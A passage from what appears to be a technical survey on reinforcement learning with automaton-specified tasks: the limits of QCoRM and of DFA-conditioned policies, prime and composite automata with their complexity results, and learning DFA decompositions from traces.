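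Random exploration can correct this. After one random step to the right, the right-hand cup is closer, so the robot continues towards it and finishes in five steps. QCoRM then starts to lower its estimate of the best episode. If the better route began with a long detour, the agent might need many random moves in a row to find it.

In a random environment, the low-level policies may be unable to represent optimal behaviour. Suppose the robot first goes down one of three one-way passages, chosen uniformly at random. One contains a cup, one contains a plate and one is empty, and all three end at the spot between the two doors. The state records only the robot's cell. The table shows the number of steps from that spot.

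| What the robot still needs | Best possible | Both policies go left | Cup policy goes right, plate policy goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Plate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 3.67 | 4.33 | 4 |

For the optimal average, both policies must go left when the robot needs one item, but one of them must go right when it needs two. Neither policy can distinguish these cases, so the best average they can reach is four steps, however long they train. Random starting positions can cause the same conflict because the robot may pass through the same cell with different items remaining.

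Random outcomes also distort QCoRM's estimate of the best episode length. QCoRM changes the estimate only after an episode at least as short as the current estimate, so the estimate never rises. If moves sometimes fail, the estimate falls towards the length of the luckiest episode, and the agent receives a reduced reward for most episodes even when it follows the best policy.

The claim of global optimality therefore does not hold for MDPs in general. If the low-level policies also took the agenda as input, the cup and plate policies would no longer conflict, but a table for the low-level policies would again grow exponentially.

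### Policies that receive the whole task

A neural network can take the agenda as input without storing a separate value for every subset. The policies of Yalcinkaya and colleagues receive a set of DFAs, all of which the agent must satisfy. Their software turns the set into one graph, with a node for each state, a node for each transition between different states, and an "AND" node connected to the current state of each DFA. For ten reach goals, the graph has 31 nodes, while the flat automaton has 1,024 states.

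A graph neural network then passes information between neighbouring nodes for eight rounds. This produces a list of 32 numbers at the "AND" node, called an embedding, which the policy receives along with its observation of the environment. After each move, the software updates the DFAs and recomputes the embedding, so the policy always has a description of the remaining work.

Learning to read automata and to move around at the same time proved difficult, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues first trained the graph network in an artificial environment where the agent just chooses the next event. The training tasks were random sets of up to five DFAs with up to ten states each. Most of the DFAs were made by taking a chain of reach-avoid steps, in which the agent must cause one event while avoiding others, and changing some transitions at random. In a grid environment called Letterworld, policies that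 used the pretrained network without training it further satisfied over 95% of such tasks, while policies without pretraining barely learned.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tested whether the agent would complete one subgoal in a place that left it badly positioned for the next. The agent had to visit an orange square and then a green one, and the nearer of two orange squares was further from the green square. A planner that handles one subgoal at a time picks the nearer orange square, but their policy learned the shortest route overall.

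*Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer et al., 2025), a follow-up paper, gives the approach some theoretical support. It proves that, for certain learning algorithms, the number of clearly suboptimal moves is at most polynomial in the number of environment states multiplied by the number of DFAs the agent may encounter. But a collection of DFAs that includes the task of collecting n items must also include a DFA for every possible agenda, so it has at least 2^n DFAs. The theorem therefore still allows the number of clearly suboptimal moves during training to grow exponentially with n.

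Their second result is that if training reaches the exact optimum and the network is large enough, two DFAs receive the same embedding only if they represent the same task, so a policy loses nothing by using embeddings instead of the DFAs themselves. The training algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach that optimum. In tests with five seeds, the network gave different embeddings to all the different tasks they sampled, including DFAs with 11 to 20 states, although it had trained only on DFAs with at most ten.

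These tests used single DFAs instead of sets of DFAs. A flat DFA with at most 20 states can represent at most four unordered items, since five need 32 states.

### What happens with more subgoals

Few experiments vary only the number of unordered subgoals. In the artificial environment of the 2024 paper, Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested their network on sets of one to ten DFAs, each with a single reach-avoid step. The network satisfied nearly 100% of them, although it had trained on at most five DFAs at a time. An older type of graph network satisfied about 80%. With up to five DFAs and chains of up to five steps, their network satisfied nearly 90% and the older type about 80%.

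Policies in a continuous environment also worked with up to ten DFAs when each one was short. But the number of DFAs in each test task was drawn uniformly from one to ten, so only a tenth of the tasks had all ten. The tests also measured how often the agent completed the task, not how close its route was to the optimal length. An agent that always took twice as long as necessary could still score 100% if it finished within the time limit.

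Abate and colleagues condition their policy on the formula still to be satisfied. One of the policy's inputs is trueness, the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula when each temporal part counts as a separate variable. A task to reach ten items has a trueness of 1/1,024, and reaching any one of them raises it to 2/1,024. This change is small and the same for every item, though the policy also receives rescaled versions of it. The agent can therefore use trueness to tell which items are useful, but it has to judge from its surroundings which to reach first.

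In one family of test tasks, the agent must reach a goal while obeying several rules of the form "if this happens, do that". The table compares the success rates of this policy and LTL2Action, an earlier method that reads the formula's syntax tree. Each rate is an average over five seeds with 500 episodes each.

| Environment | Rules | Average states in the automaton | LTL2Action | Abate and colleagues |
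|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letterworld | 5 | 56 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Letterworld | 8 | 300 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Coloured zones | 5 | 28 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Coloured zones | 8 | 107 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The newer policy's performance barely declined, but it needed fewer than three automaton states per episode on average. The agent therefore triggered few of the rules, so the test gives little evidence about whether it can handle eight obligations at once. The tasks with eight rules also allowed two responses per rule instead of three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of rules.

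A third method, DeepLTL, failed to choose an action within ten minutes on these tasks because it lists every path through the automaton before it acts. The method of Jackermeier and colleagues uses the same search to find sequences of subgoals, then gives the policy one sequence at a time. The policy can look ahead along its sequence and avoid reaching one subgoal in a state that is bad for the next. But n items that can be collected in any order give n! sequences, even if the agent collects only one at a time.

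*Tensorized Automata* (2026) groups 32 test tasks by the size of their DFAs. In one of its two reward settings, policies that received the remaining task scored 0.64 on DFAs with up to 10 states, 0.88 on those with 11 to 32, and 0.99 on those with 33 to 128. Policies that received only the original task scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.74. Larger DFAs did not hurt performance, but the largest group contained only four tasks. Scores also rose with DFA size for policies that received no information about the task, which suggests that the tasks with larger DFAs were easier.

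*Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite, includes a conveyor-belt task in which the right belt depends on a much later subgoal. Methods given only the current subgoal could not choose correctly, while most methods given the whole task kept high success rates up to the longest version, k = 32. Learning to look that far ahead was much harder when useful rewards were harder to find. *Jaxolotl* also concludes that access to the whole task does not guarantee good planning, since the policy still has to learn to use the information. Its subgoals come in a fixed sequence, so the number of agendas does not grow exponentially.

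### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would measure both kinds of loss as the number of unordered subgoals increases. A 10 × 10 grid with up to 12 items would be enough. It has at most 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 combinations of cell and subset of items, so a program could compute the optimal number of steps, T*, exactly. The program could also compute T_sep by fixing the separately trained policies and finding their best order.

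The experiment should compare items that have one location with items that have several, fixed starts with random ones, and reliable moves with moves that sometimes fail. It should include separately trained policies, QCoRM with and without the agenda as an input, and a policy conditioned on a set of DFAs. The DFA-conditioned policy could be trained on up to five items and then tested on six to twelve, with results reported separately for each number.

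If T_sep stays close to T* as items are added, separate training loses little and the remaining problem is choosing the order. If the gap widens when items have several locations, the policies need information about which other items remain. The two-door example implies that QCoRM can match the optimum with a fixed start and reliable moves. Without the agenda, however, it will fall short in some random environments, even with unlimited training. There is no such theoretical prediction for the policy conditioned on DFAs, and only the results for six to twelve items would show whether its routes stay close to optimal.

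## Whether a small representation can be found from an automaton or from traces

Factored automata and separately trained policies both require the task to be already divided into subgoals. When a user writes the task as F p1 ∧ F p2 ∧ F p3, software can get the subgoals by splitting the formula at each ∧. But sometimes the software has only the finished automaton, or only a set of traces that ended in success or failure, and must find the subgoals itself.

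### Composite and prime automata

Kupferman and Mosheiff (2014), in *Prime Languages*, call a DFA for a task composite if it can be replaced by several DFAs that each have fewer states than the smallest DFA for the task. A trace must satisfy the task exactly when all of these DFAs accept it. A DFA that is not composite is prime.

The automaton for n reach goals is composite when n is at least two, since it has 2^n states and the automata for F p1 to F pn have two each. Other divisions also work. For example, ten two-state automata can handle ten goals, as can two 32-state automata with five goals each.

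A composite DFA can't always be replaced with much smaller ones. A 1,024-state DFA is composite even if the DFAs that replace it need 1,023 states each. Kupferman and Mosheiff therefore define the depth of a DFA as the smallest k for which DFAs with at most k states can together replace it. For a conjunction of n reach goals, the depth is 2, however large n is.

Tasks with a fixed order are prime. Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen and later the office, a task whose smallest DFA has three states. No two-state DFA can accept every trace that satisfies this task and also reject "office, kitchen". Such a DFA would be in a rejecting state after "office, kitchen", and one more visit to the office would complete the task, so that visit must lead to the other state, which must be accepting. The DFA can never leave the accepting state, because nothing undoes a completed task. It cannot start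 there, or it would accept everything. So it starts in the rejecting state, and the first visit to the office moves it to the accepting state for good, which means it accepts "office, kitchen" after all.

Every two-state DFA that accepts all the correct traces therefore also accepts this incorrect trace, so no set of these DFAs can replace the original. Kupferman and Mosheiff call such a trace a primality witness and construct one for every fixed sequence of events.

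### Splitting a given automaton

One way to find smaller automata is to merge states of the original. The software sorts the states into groups so that each label takes all the states in a group to the same next group. Each group becomes one state of a smaller DFA, which is accepting if the group contains an accepting state. This DFA accepts everything the original accepts and possibly more. Kupferman and Mosheiff show that a set of such groupings can replace the original if, for every rejecting state, at least one grouping puts it in a group with no accepting states. Software can check in polynomial time whether such a set exists.

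On the three-item cube, grouping the eight states by whether they contain item 1 gives the two-state automaton for F p1. Every state except {1,2,3} lacks some item, and the grouping for that item separates the state from {1,2,3}. The three groupings, one per item, therefore recover the three subgoals.

With the hazard added, the failure state can join the states that contain item 1, but not the states that lack it, because picking up item 1 moves those states to the other group and leaves the failure state unchanged. The resulting two-state automaton represents F(p1 ∨ b), "eventually item 1 or the hazard", instead of F p1. The two formulas are equivalent when combined with G ¬b, but the automaton does not match the subgoal the user intended.

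*Decomposition of Automata Recognizing Ideals* (Héam and Jecker, 2026) gives a faster method for tasks, such as collecting items, that stay complete when extra events are inserted anywhere in the trace. It proves that a minimal DFA for such a task is composite whenever it has two states where neither can reach the other, such as {1} and {2} on the cube.

Their algorithm finds the first state where the paths divide and builds one DFA for each state immediately after it. On the cube, the paths first divide at ∅. To build the DFA for {1}, the algorithm keeps ∅ and the four sets that contain item 1, and redirects the transitions that led to other sets, so picking up item 2 first now leads to {1,2}. This DFA treats item 1 as collected after the first pickup of any item, so it represents F p2 ∧ F p3. The three DFAs together check every pair of items, and a second round splits each pair into single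 items.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the square of the number of events. This is fast relative to the input, but the input already has 2^n states. With thirty items, the software would need an automaton with more than a billion states before it could start. Splitting an automaton can help a planner or a learning agent later, but it does not avoid the state explosion.

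### The difficulty of the general case

Kupferman and Mosheiff also give an algorithm for arbitrary DFAs. It takes every smaller DFA that accepts all the traces the original accepts, and checks whether these DFAs together reject every other trace. There are exponentially many such DFAs, so their product can have doubly exponentially many states. The algorithm explores the product without storing it, which takes exponential memory, so the problem is in EXPSPACE. They proved only a much weaker lower bound, NL-hardness, which means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem a nondeterministic program can solve with logarithmic memory. All of those problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

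For tasks that only finitely many traces satisfy, such as tasks with a deadline, *Decomposing Finite Languages* (Spenner, 2023) proved that the problem is NL-complete, and therefore solvable in polynomial time. For general DFAs, *Deciding DFA-Primality is NP-Hard* (Spenner, 2026) proved that it is NP-hard, the first improvement on either of the 2014 bounds.

Two five-state automata that differ in one transition illustrate the idea behind the 2026 proof. Each has three working states, a permanent success state and a permanent failure state, and only the failure state rejects. Both automata reject the trace "a, b, b" after passing through all three working states. A smaller DFA has at most two working states, so it must repeat a state while reading "a, b". It then cannot distinguish the full trace from the shorter trace that remains when the part between the repeats is removed. That shorter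 trace could be "b, b", "b" or "a, b".

In one automaton, "b, b" also fails, and so does any number of a's followed by "b, b". A smaller DFA that stays in its start state while reading a's can therefore reject all of these traces, so the automaton is composite. In the other automaton, an initial b leads directly to success, and all three shorter traces are acceptable. No smaller DFA can reject "a, b, b" without also rejecting an acceptable trace, so this automaton is prime.

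Spenner's reduction from satisfiability applies the same idea to a larger automaton. Given a formula with r variables and s clauses, it builds a DFA whose decisive traces begin with a string u of r bits, one giving the value of each variable, followed by padding. The DFA is designed so that u is the only part of the trace a smaller DFA could safely repeat or leave out.

Repeating u makes the original DFA check one clause after another. If u satisfies every clause, the DFA reaches permanent success after s + 2 repetitions. A smaller DFA cannot reject that longer trace, so it cannot reject the trace with a single u either, which makes the single-u trace a primality witness. If u violates some clause, the original DFA rejects the trace no matter how many times u is repeated, and a smaller DFA can do the same. The DFA is therefore prime exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

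This result means that no polynomial-time algorithm can recognise every composite automaton unless P = NP. Héam and Jecker's algorithm still applies to reach goals, so the result does not make them hard to separate.

### What a flat learner infers from traces

A flat learner looks for the smallest single DFA that accepts every successful trace and rejects every failed one. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 proof that deciding whether a DFA of a given size fits the traces is NP-complete, and a 1993 proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation of the smallest size.

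The search space grows quickly with the number of states, because N states and k possible events allow N^(Nk) transition tables. That gives 2^72 tables for the three-item cube and 2^2304 for the 64-state automaton that tracks six items, though practical learners avoid checking most of them.

A learner that always finds the smallest DFA can still return the wrong task. Suppose an agent has found one good route, so all its successful traces contain items 1, 2 and 3 in that order. A four-state automaton that requires this order accepts all these traces and rejects every trace that lacks an item, so it fits the data however many failures the learner sees. The learner will not choose the correct automaton, because it has eight states. With ten items, the fixed-order automaton has 11 states and the correct one has 1,024. Splitting the learned automaton does not help, because a fixed-order automaton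 is prime.

Seeing more orders is not enough either. Suppose the traces include all six orders of three items as successes and all their incomplete beginnings as failures. A four-state automaton that only counts pickups fits all of these traces. To rule it out, the learner needs a failed trace with a repeated pickup, such as items 1, 1 and 2.

A flat learner can return the full subset automaton only if the traces pass through every subset state, because it could delete an unvisited state and still fit the data. A trace that adds one item at a time passes through only one set of each size. Ten items have 252 sets of five, so the learner needs at least 252 traces, and with twenty items it needs at least 184,756.

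### The length of a description

Some learners choose the machine with the shortest description instead of the one with the fewest states. Which machine they choose then depends on whether they describe tasks as flat or factored automata.

Suppose there are six items and each label contains one event. A transition table for the subset automaton has 64 × 6 = 384 entries. Each entry needs six bits to identify one of 64 states, so the table takes 2,304 bits. Six separate two-state automata have 12 one-bit entries each, for a total of 72 bits.

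The second column of the table gives these lengths. The third gives values from the formula that Lauffer and colleagues use, which leaves out transitions that do not change the state. The formula uses natural logarithms, so its values can be compared with each other but not with those in the second column.

| Machine for six items | Full transition table (bits) | Formula of Lauffer and colleagues |
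|---|---|---|
| Subset automaton, 64 states | 2,304 | 1,964 |
| Pickup counter, 7 states | 126 | 219 |
| Fixed-order automaton, 7 states | 126 | 48 |
| Six two-state automata | 72 | 45 |

A learner that can describe only flat automata will choose the fixed-order automaton over the correct one as long as the traces are consistent with a fixed order. If the learner can also describe sets of automata, the correct task has the shortest description of the four. The fixed-order automaton's description does not get shorter, because no set of smaller automata can replace it.

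The margin over the fixed-order automaton is 54 bits with full tables but only about 3 units with the formula, so a different encoding could reverse the choice. The traces must also rule out even simpler tasks. For example, a single two-state automaton that requires only item 6 takes 12 bits, and it fits the traces until the learner sees a failed one that contains item 6.

### Learning several automata at once

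Lauffer and colleagues presented the first algorithm for decomposition identification, the problem of finding several small DFAs that together accept all the successful traces and reject all the failed ones. The user supplies the traces and the number of DFAs.

The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, which has one node for every distinct beginning of a trace. It marks the nodes where a successful or failed trace ends. It then assigns every node to a state in each DFA. Nodes assigned to the same state merge, and the tree's branches determine the transitions.

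The table shows a solution for two items, with "1, 2" and "2, 1" as successes and their incomplete beginnings as failures.

| Node | Outcome | State in DFA 1 | State in DFA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | failure | waiting | waiting |
| 1 | failure | done | waiting |
| 2 | failure | waiting | done |
| 1, 2 | success | done | done |
| 2, 1 | success | done | done |

Every DFA must accept each successful trace, but at least one DFA must reject each failed trace. In the table, DFA 1 accepts the failed trace "1" because its subgoal is complete, and DFA 2 rejects it. If every DFA had to reject every failed trace, each would have to fit all the traces on its own, and dividing the task would save no states.

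For given sizes, the algorithm writes these rules as a propositional formula. Its variables represent which state each node belongs to, where each transition leads and which states accept. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist.

The algorithm begins with the smallest possible sizes. When the solver finds no solution, the algorithm adds one state to one of the DFAs and tries again. It does not enlarge a solution it has already found. The result is the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no DFA can be made smaller without making another larger. A pair of three-state DFAs and a pair with two and four states can both be on the frontier, because the second pair has one smaller DFA and one larger DFA than the first.

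For n reach goals, the search first tries n two-state DFAs, because no useful DFA has fewer states, and it stops there. This works only if the user already knows the number of subgoals and asks for n DFAs.

### Results on examples and demonstrations

Lauffer and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks made of several ordering requirements, such as "a before b and c before d". Given ten traces, half of them successful, and a limit of ten minutes, it found up to 11 DFAs with two symbols and up to 8 with four. In tests with more traces, it handled up to 60 traces with four DFAs and two symbols, and up to 190 traces with two DFAs and four symbols.

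The flat learner they compared against was faster. They attribute this to the extra work of finding the whole Pareto frontier and to the problem being inherently harder. But the test did not require the flat learner to find a large automaton. Even for six unordered items, ten traces are too few to rule out every automaton with fewer than 64 states, because there are 20 sets of three items and each must appear in a different trace. The comparison therefore does not show which method is faster when the flat automaton has to be exponentially large.

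The decomposition had a clearer benefit in an experiment with demonstrations. An agent moved on a grid of coloured cells, where wind sometimes pushed it south. It had to reach one colour and avoid another, and if it touched a third, it had to touch a fourth before reaching the goal. The learner received two demonstrations and no labelled failures. It used an existing method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search, which proposes labelled traces, uses an identification algorithm to find a task that fits them, and searches for the task that minimizes the combined description length of the task and the demonstrations.

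With decomposition identification, the method found three DFAs that together matched the task exactly. The flat DFA from earlier work on the same example allowed a sequence of visits that the task forbids. Both versions took about as long, and most of that time went to proposing labelled traces, which numbered fewer than 60. The result fits the argument from description length, but it comes from a single task.

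### Smaller encodings and fewer total states

The prefix tree grows with the number and length of the traces, and the solver's formula grows with it. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with a three-valued DFA, whose states are accepting, rejecting or "don't care". The software works backward from the ends of the traces, merging nodes that have the same outcome and the same successors. In one set of traces of length ten over five symbols, this reduced 3,369,694 nodes to 443,763.

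Nodes that lead to a failed trace stay separate. Different DFAs may reject different failed traces, so the solver has to check each one individually. When Meng and colleagues also merged these nodes, the solver sometimes returned DFAs that did not fit the traces.

The table shows how many random samples each of the two encodings solved, with ten minutes and 15 GB of memory for each.

| DFAs requested | Prefix tree, 2 symbols (of 460) | Three-valued, 2 symbols (of 460) | Prefix tree, 4 symbols (of 1,090) | Three-valued, 4 symbols (of 1,090) |
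|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 460 | 1,058 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 460 | 460 | 129 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 460 | 460 | 85 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 456 | 460 | 72 | 1,090 |
| 6 | 92 | 460 | 72 | 1,089 |

The new encoding was between 1.4 and 80.3 times faster on samples where both encodings needed at least five seconds. It was slower on the easiest samples, taking over two seconds where the prefix-tree encoding took less than one, because merging the nodes takes time.

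Meng and colleagues introduced a second objective, minimizing the total number of states, which lets the software choose the number of DFAs. For each total, it tries every way of dividing the states among DFAs with at least two states each, starting with the most even division. A total of ten, for example, has 12 possible divisions, from five two-state DFAs to a single ten-state DFA.

The user no longer has to know the number of subgoals, but the new objective can favour the wrong task. Three two-state automata have six states in total, while the fixed-order automaton for three items has four. If all the successful traces follow one order, the software will not choose the three subgoals. Even if the traces cover every order, the four-state pickup counter fits them until one contains a repeated pickup. For six items, the correct automata have 12 states in total and either wrong one has seven,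 although the correct automata have the shorter description. Counting states ignores that naming one of seven states takes more bits than naming one of two.

### Decompositions that fit but miss the subgoals

Fixing the number of DFAs does not always identify the subgoals either. In the two-item example, DFA 1 could switch between its two states at every pickup of item 1, so it accepts only after an odd number of pickups. This DFA is the same size as the one for F p1 and classifies all five traces the same way. A successful trace with two pickups of item 1 and one of item 2 would rule it out.

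A learner allowed enough DFAs can fit any sample by memorising the failed traces, using one DFA for each. For a failed trace of length m, a DFA with m + 2 states can reject that trace and accept every other. This solution gives no information about traces the learner has not seen, but Meng and colleagues use it to prove that their search for the fewest states always ends.

The samples in their tests were also small, each with 5 to 100 successful traces, the same number of failures, and at most ten events per trace. The search for the fewest total states solved all the samples with two or four symbols, 919 of 1,150 with six, 689 of 1,190 with eight and 783 of 1,210 with ten. None of its solutions had more than ten states in total, while ten separate reach goals would have 20.

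Neither set of experiments involved an agent that gathers its own traces during training, as the learners of hierarchies and first-order machines do. Such an agent may try the subgoals in many orders at first and then settle on one. Once it has settled, its new successful traces no longer show whether the order is free or fixed.

### Choosing which traces to try

An active learner can avoid this problem by choosing its own traces. It uses membership queries to check whether a particular trace satisfies the task, and equivalence queries to check whether its current automaton is correct. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) applies this approach to systems of components that run in parallel and synchronise on shared actions. In practice, the paper explains, a membership query is a test on the real system, and a series of tests replaces an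 equivalence query.

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) extends the approach to components with timing constraints. It uses a separate learner for each component, although the teacher can answer questions only about the whole system. Reach goals pose a similar difficulty, because a successful trace shows that every subgoal is complete, but a failed one does not show which subgoals are incomplete.

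If a learner already knows that a task is a conjunction of reach goals, it can find out which of ten items the task includes with ten queries. Each query is a trace that reaches all but one of the items, with a different item left out each time. The trace fails exactly when the omitted item is required. A flat learner without this knowledge needs at least 252 traces to find the full automaton for ten items. Much of the saving comes from knowing the form of the task in advance. The agent must also be able to carry out each trace, which is easy if it can leave an item behind but may be impossible if the only route to one item passes over another.
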